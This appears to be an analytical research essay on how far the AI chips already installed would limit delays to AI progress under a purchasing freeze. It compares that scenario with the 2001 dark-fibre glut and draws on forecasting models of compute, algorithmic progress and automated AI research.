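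In December 2001, dark fibre, which has no equipment to send light through it, made up 80% of the American supply, according to Channel Futures (2001). Much of the rest was nearly empty. Laser Focus World reported one estimate that traffic filled only 5% to 15% of the capacity of a fully equipped internet backbone, and another that carriers used a tenth of the available wavelengths of light on working fibres.

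Light Reading reported that the fibre manufacturers Corning and OFS disputed that there was a glut, arguing that capacity already in service was much closer to demand. They had a point, but carriers could switch on more capacity, and they named plummeting prices as their main concern.

The surplus lasted longer than some analysts expected. A study by the research firm TeleChoice, described in Channel Futures, projected that dark fibre between the twelve largest American cities would run out by 2004 in two of three scenarios. In February 2006, *Light at End of Fiber Slump* (2006) still found more than enough capacity in service for the heaviest users, although transatlantic traffic had grown by about 40% in the previous year and one buyer had heard that prices were rising again. That April, Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* (2006) reported that carriers were putting long-idle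 capacity to use and adding wavelengths to their cables.

The formula for headroom fits this history fairly well. If traffic filled a tenth of the backbone, it could grow tenfold before the backbone was full. That would take 3.3 years if traffic doubled every year and 6.8 years if it grew by 40% a year. The recovery came about five years after the crash, which is between the two. AI training runs would use up the same tenfold headroom in only 1.4 years.

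### Why busy chips are different from idle fibre

Most of the fibre was idle, so a company that wanted more could light it without taking any from another user. AI chips have no reserve of that size. The nearest equivalent is hardware that buyers had received but not yet switched on, which made up 20% to 40% of all the computing power sold by the end of 2025. Installing it would multiply the running fleet by 1.25 to 1.67, enough for two to four months of growth at fivefold a year. Any further growth would have to come from chips already in use.

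Fibre bandwidth became cheap after 2001 because supply had outgrown demand, whereas rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026. The two cases would be more alike if demand for AI collapsed and left many chips idle.

For training runs, how soon chips wear out matters less than how busy they are, because runs growing fivefold a year would exhaust their headroom long before most of the chips failed. Commentators usually stress that chips wear out sooner than fibre. Transformer, for example, notes that the ducts around fibre last for decades, while an AI data centre may be useful for only three to five years. Wear would matter if developers wanted to sustain a given size of run for a decade.

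The cable was a small part of a fibre network's cost, according to Laser Focus World, and carriers could multiply its capacity by fitting new equipment at each end. They kept buying that equipment after the crash. A purchase stop would rule out the equivalent upgrade in data centres, where the building and its power connection are like the cable and the chips are like the equipment. The buildings could take a new generation of chips when purchases resumed, but until then they would add no computing power.

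## How much delay the fleet would prevent

AI models can keep improving after training runs stop growing, because researchers keep finding better algorithms. But finding them requires experiments, which also need chips. Any estimate of how much a spending freeze would delay AI progress therefore depends on how much progress comes from larger runs, how much from better algorithms, and how fast algorithms would improve if the compute for experiments stopped growing.

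Most published calculations compare a freeze with continued growth, so they measure the delay a freeze would cause even if the installed chips kept working. One compares a frozen fleet with a much smaller one, which comes closer to measuring the delay the installed chips would prevent.

### An equation linking compute to capability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon for software tasks at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly.

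In their model, time horizon depends on effective compute, *A × C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve according to a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

*dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ*

*E* is experiment compute. The exponent *λ* sets how much faster research goes with more experiments, and *β* sets how much harder further improvements become as algorithms get better. If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic progress settles at *λ/β* times that rate. The time horizon then follows

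*growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + (λ/β) × growth in experiment compute)*

where every growth rate is logarithmic. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *γ* at 0.454 and use a value of about 0.95 for *λ/β*, from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stay the same. If both kinds of compute quadrupled every year, the time horizon would double every 6.8 months, close to the observed seven.

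The equation requires *γ* to be the same for small and large models. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms. A single value of *γ* explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, over about a 10,000-fold range of training compute. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This may be partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, so the ratio of data to parameters varied with model size. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%. Two families are a small sample, and most of the time horizons came from converting scores on other benchmarks.

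### From slower growth to a freeze

Whitfill and colleagues applied the equation to OpenAI's spending forecasts, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those forecasts, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. With that slowdown, AI would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

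Harder milestones are delayed longer because AI reaches them after more years of slow growth. The delays would also be longer if the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen results is real. In a version of the model that includes it, the delay for one-week tasks is seven years instead of two.

OpenAI's spending keeps rising throughout this projection, so a freeze would be much more severe. If neither kind of compute grew, the equation implies that time horizon would stop growing once algorithms had adjusted. Whitfill and colleagues expect this adjustment to take months while compute is growing fast, but it takes far longer when growth stops.

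If algorithms were becoming 3.5 times as efficient each year before the freeze, as the paper estimates, and *β* is 1, the equation for *A* implies that they would become about 4.8 times as efficient over the next three years with experiment compute held constant. At the old pace, they would become 43 times as efficient. The time horizon would double in those three years. It used to double in seven months, so a three-year freeze would set progress back by about 2.4 years. The paper does not give *β* separately from *λ*. If *β* were 0.5, progress would fade more slowly and the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2.6.

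An appendix adds researchers to the equation and assumes that OpenAI's staff keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 each year. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Because the equation is linear, stopping the growth of compute would eventually reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 90%.

### The trade between a larger run and experiments

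These projections leave out the main way developers could use the existing fleet to enlarge their runs, which is to give a rising share of their chips to one run. Whitfill and colleagues assume instead that training and experiments each keep a constant share of a developer's research compute.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of research compute and uses 10 for its final training run and 90 for experiments, roughly the division Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024. Raising the run to 50 units makes it five times as large but cuts experiments from 90 to 50. The developer gets this increase only once, but its algorithms improve more slowly for as long as the new division lasts.

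If *λ/β* is 0.95, algorithms would eventually be 43% less efficient than with 90 units of experiments. The fivefold increase in training compute would then increase effective compute by a factor of only about 2.9. At the old pace of progress, the larger run adds about seven months of growth in time horizon at first, and about five months once the loss from running fewer experiments has built up.

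A second appendix works out the error from holding the shares constant. The growth of effective compute gains an extra term:

*(experiments' share − (λ/β) × training's share) × (growth in training compute − growth in experiment compute)*

The term is zero if both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, or if the first bracket is zero. Whitfill and colleagues consider both conditions plausible. When a developer moves chips from experiments into a larger training run, training compute grows while experiment compute shrinks, so the first condition fails. The second condition also fails if training gets only a tenth of research compute, a share the paper uses in another calculation. The first bracket is then 0.9 − 0.095, or about 0.8. The main result therefore overstates the delay at the start of a freeze in which developers move chips into larger runs.

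The bracket reaches zero when training has 51% of research compute. According to the model, that is the best long-run split, and moving more chips into training would do harm. But OpenAI gave final training runs only about a tenth of its research compute, despite having good reasons to care about the quality of its AI models. Perhaps it was wrong, or perhaps experiments are worth more than the model allows. Some work counted as experiments, such as generating training data, also feeds directly into the final AI model, and a developer needs trial runs before it can risk a much larger run.

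The value of the trade depends heavily on *λ/β*. Moving from 10 units to 50 helps in the long run only if *λ/β* is below about 2.7. If 10 units were the best division, *λ/β* would have to be 9, and the move would eventually leave effective compute about 40 times lower than staying at 10 would. Even then, the developer would benefit from the larger run before most of the loss set in, so a temporary shift could still make sense in a short freeze.

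The same equation gives a rough estimate of how much delay the fleet could prevent by supplying 1.3 years of larger runs after purchases stop. Runs would grow about eightfold in that time, which would make the time horizon 2.6 times as long. That is nine or ten months of progress at the old pace. However, the last run would take all of OpenAI's research capacity for about six months. If the company's algorithms did not improve during those months, it would lose the equivalent of about three months of progress. Larger runs would then prevent six or seven months of delay.

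### Why the date of a halt matters

The AI Futures Model gives much longer delays for some freezes and much shorter ones for others. The group behind AI 2027, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, built it to forecast when AI will take over AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines an automated coder as an AI that could replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. Later milestones lead to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all mental work. In most of the model's simulations, better software contributes more to this progress than more training compute does.

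The next table shows the model's results, using Kokotajlo's parameter estimates, if a developer's training and experiment compute stop growing on a given date.

| Compute stops growing | Automated coder | From the halt to an automated coder | From an automated coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | – | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | About 12 years instead of 3 | Well over 5 years |
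| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 2.2 years instead of 1.2 | 4 years |

A halt in 2027 delays the automated coder by nine years, while a halt in 2029 delays it by only one. In both cases the developer keeps all its chips.

The later halt leaves the developer with many more chips. In the model's inputs, experiment compute grows about threefold a year, slowing to twofold by 2030 if AI has not transformed the economy by then, so two more years multiply it by between four and nine. The developer also has much less left to do in 2029, because it is already within 15 months of an automated coder.

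A halt has almost no effect at first, which also favours the later date. On the first day the developer has as many chips as it would have had anyway, and the shortfall builds up only as the missing growth accumulates. A developer that was close to the milestone reaches it before the shortfall becomes large.

A rough calculation explains the fourfold slowdown after a 2027 halt. Interviews and surveys of researchers suggested that ten times as much experiment compute would increase research effort, the overall input to finding better algorithms, by a factor of about 2.5. Doubling or tripling experiment compute each year would therefore raise research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year. Growth in the number of researchers adds another factor of 1.1 to 1.2, so experiment compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort.

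Without it, the pace of algorithmic progress would fall gradually towards 30% of what it would otherwise have been, and might average about 50% over the first 12 years. Growth in training compute, which supplied roughly half of all progress, would also stop. Algorithms supplied the other half, so halving their pace would leave overall progress at about a quarter of its usual rate. This calculation ignores AI's growing contribution to research, which the model includes.

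The halt dates mark when a developer's compute stops growing, which would be some time after purchases ended because chips already on order would still arrive. Chips on order at the end of 2025 would have made the running fleet 1.67 times as large, equal to almost half a year's growth at a rate of threefold per year. Between the two halts in the table, each additional year of growth shortens the delay by four years on average, so a similar backlog at the start of 2027 might shorten the nine-year delay by about two years. This estimate is rough because the true relation is probably not linear.

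The dates are less reliable than the reasons for the difference between them. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, compared with eight in METR's alternative. Changing just one of the 33, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

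The AI Futures group has since reduced its reliance on time horizons. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today and expects an automated coder to correspond to about 20. He estimates that uplift minus one doubles every five months, so the rise from 1 to 19 would take just over four doublings, or about 21 months.

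That simple forecast puts the automated coder in spring 2028. If it is right, a developer whose compute stopped growing at the start of 2027 would be about 16 months from the milestone, nearly as close as the developer in the 2029 halt. The nine-year estimate would then be badly out of date, and a freeze starting in a few months might delay the automated coder by closer to one year. Kokotajlo's estimate of present uplift is uncertain, though. He treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while an Anthropic staff survey averaged 4.

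### What a tenth of the fleet would achieve

The calculation that comes closest to valuing the installed chips uses a modified version of the AI Futures Model. It compares two developers that have just reached the same milestone. One keeps all its research compute, the other loses nine-tenths of it, and neither can add more. The second developer takes about six times as long as the first to reach the next milestone, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

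Progress that takes a developer with the full fleet one year would therefore take a developer with a tenth of it six years. In a freeze, keeping the other nine-tenths prevents about five years of delay for every year of progress the full fleet would allow, or between two and a half and seven years across the interval.

Earlier models would have given a different answer because of how they calculate effective compute. Davidson's takeoff report for Open Philanthropy, Epoch AI's *GATE* and the original AI Futures Model all multiply training compute by the efficiency of today's algorithms, which credits a developer with training it has not done.

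Suppose a developer has done 100 units of training and can do another 100 each year. At the start of the year, its researchers find algorithms that are three times as efficient. Multiplying all its training, old and new, by three gives 600 units of effective compute at the end of the year. If the developer had lost nine-tenths of its chips and could add only 10 units, it would still end up with 330, so the loss seems to do surprisingly little harm.

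But nobody has repeated the first 100 units of training with the new algorithms. If only new training benefits from the algorithms, the developer gains 300 units over the year with all its chips and ends with 400. With a tenth of its chips, it gains 30 units and ends with 130.

A modeller could instead divide past training by ten as well, but this exaggerates the damage. The developer still has the models it has already trained, and it can improve them or use them in its research. The modified model therefore applies the efficiency of algorithms only to training as it happens:

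*dE/dt = T × S*

Here *E* is effective compute, *T* is the training compute the developer can supply each year and *S* is the efficiency of its algorithms. When *T* falls by a factor of ten, so does the rate of progress. The rate then partly recovers, because each new operation becomes more valuable as algorithms improve.

The size of the recovery depends on how hard it is to find better algorithms. If losing nine-tenths of its compute reduces a developer's research effort by a factor *m*, and *β* again sets how much harder further improvements become, the lasting slowdown *N* is

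*N^(1 + β) = m × 10^β*

Progress stays ten times slower if *β* is very large, because better algorithms can't make up for the missing chips. When *β* is close to zero, the developer can find as many improvements as it needs, and progress slows only by a factor of *m*. With *m* at 2.5 and *β* at 1, the slowdown is fivefold. At the central estimate of a sixfold slowdown, the smaller developer needs algorithms about 1.7 times as efficient as the larger one's to reach the same capability.

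The slowdown depends little on when in AI development the cut happens. It ranges from 5.2 to about 6 in the model's central case, and the median is about 5 if the cut comes two years before an automated coder. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody has measured well. The value of experiment compute is also uncertain because the estimate comes from a poll of AI researchers.

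For the halt at the start of 2029, a factor of 5 would lengthen the time to an automated coder from 2.2 years to 11. The chips the developer kept would therefore have prevented almost nine years of delay, compared with the one year that the halt itself caused. This estimate combines results from two versions of the model, so the ratio between the two delays is more informative than the exact number of years.

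A real cut could be more harmful than the equation predicts, because the equation treats AI development as one continuous training run. In practice, a developer sometimes has to train a new model from scratch to use a new design, which takes far longer with a tenth of the chips. But the equation assumes that developers cut training, experiments and their use of AI research assistants by the same proportion. A developer that found a better division would lose less.

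The same relation gives an estimate of how much the gradual failure of chips would slow progress during a freeze. If research effort responds to small losses of compute in the same way as to large ones, the slowdown factor is the factor by which compute falls, raised to the power 0.78. Losing a quarter of the fleet, as failures of 9% a year would do in three years, would make each further step take about 25% longer, and losing half would make it take about 70% longer. Failures hardly affect how soon training runs stop growing, but they would slow progress for as long as the freeze lasted.

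### Progress from algorithms alone

In a long freeze, the delay prevented depends almost entirely on whether a constant number of chips can keep producing better algorithms. The models disagree mainly because they treat research labour differently. In the basic version of the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute and fades when that compute stops growing. They point out that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster on the same hardware.

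Davidson and Houlden study that possibility in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. In their model, AI has taken over AI research, so each software improvement also provides better researchers. Progress speeds up if *r*, the return on this research, is greater than 1. They consider values between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, so they think acceleration is somewhat more likely than not. The acceleration would eventually end as software approached the limits of what the hardware could do.

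The main reason for doubt is that better researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea. The AI Futures Model falls in between. In it, automated coding alone can multiply research effort by at most 15, because experiments then become the limit. AI can get past this limit by choosing better experiments, but in some simulations that is not enough and superintelligence has to wait for more compute.

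| Model | Algorithmic progress when compute stops growing |
|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, experiment compute only | Fades towards zero |
| AI Futures Model, rough calculation without AI researchers | Slows towards 30% of the pace it would have had |
| Davidson and Houlden, after AI takes over research | Speeds up if *r* is above 1 |

The last row describes a later stage of AI development than the other two, so the forecasts conflict less than they appear to. A freeze that began well before AI could do most research might slow progress for many years, but if it began afterwards, the installed chips might be enough for rapid progress. This is partly why the two halt dates in the AI Futures Model produce such different delays.

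Past rates of algorithmic progress can't show how fast algorithms would improve if training runs stopped growing, because compute was growing at the same time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains come from changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. Frontier developers gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, far more than developers of small models did. If runs stopped growing, this source of progress would weaken even if researchers made as many discoveries as before. The paper concludes that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

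Epoch AI's experiments in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* support the same conclusion. Three improvements that work at any scale together made a small model about 3.5 times as efficient to train. Improvements that depend on scale can bring gains of 10 to 50 times or more, but only to developers with enough compute to use them. With a frozen fleet, the leading developers could still use the gains that come with today's largest runs, including some that smaller developers have never been able to use.

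Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the progress could come from better training data rather than from algorithms in the usual sense. It also warns that existing estimates could change by almost a factor of ten if some of their statistical assumptions were relaxed. Developers could still improve their data during a freeze by hiring experts to write and check examples, but they would need chips to generate data with AI.

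*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it supplies about 59% of the growth in effective compute at the low estimate and 28% at the high one. A freeze would eventually remove the contribution from compute growth, along with whatever part of algorithmic progress depends on growing experiments and larger runs.
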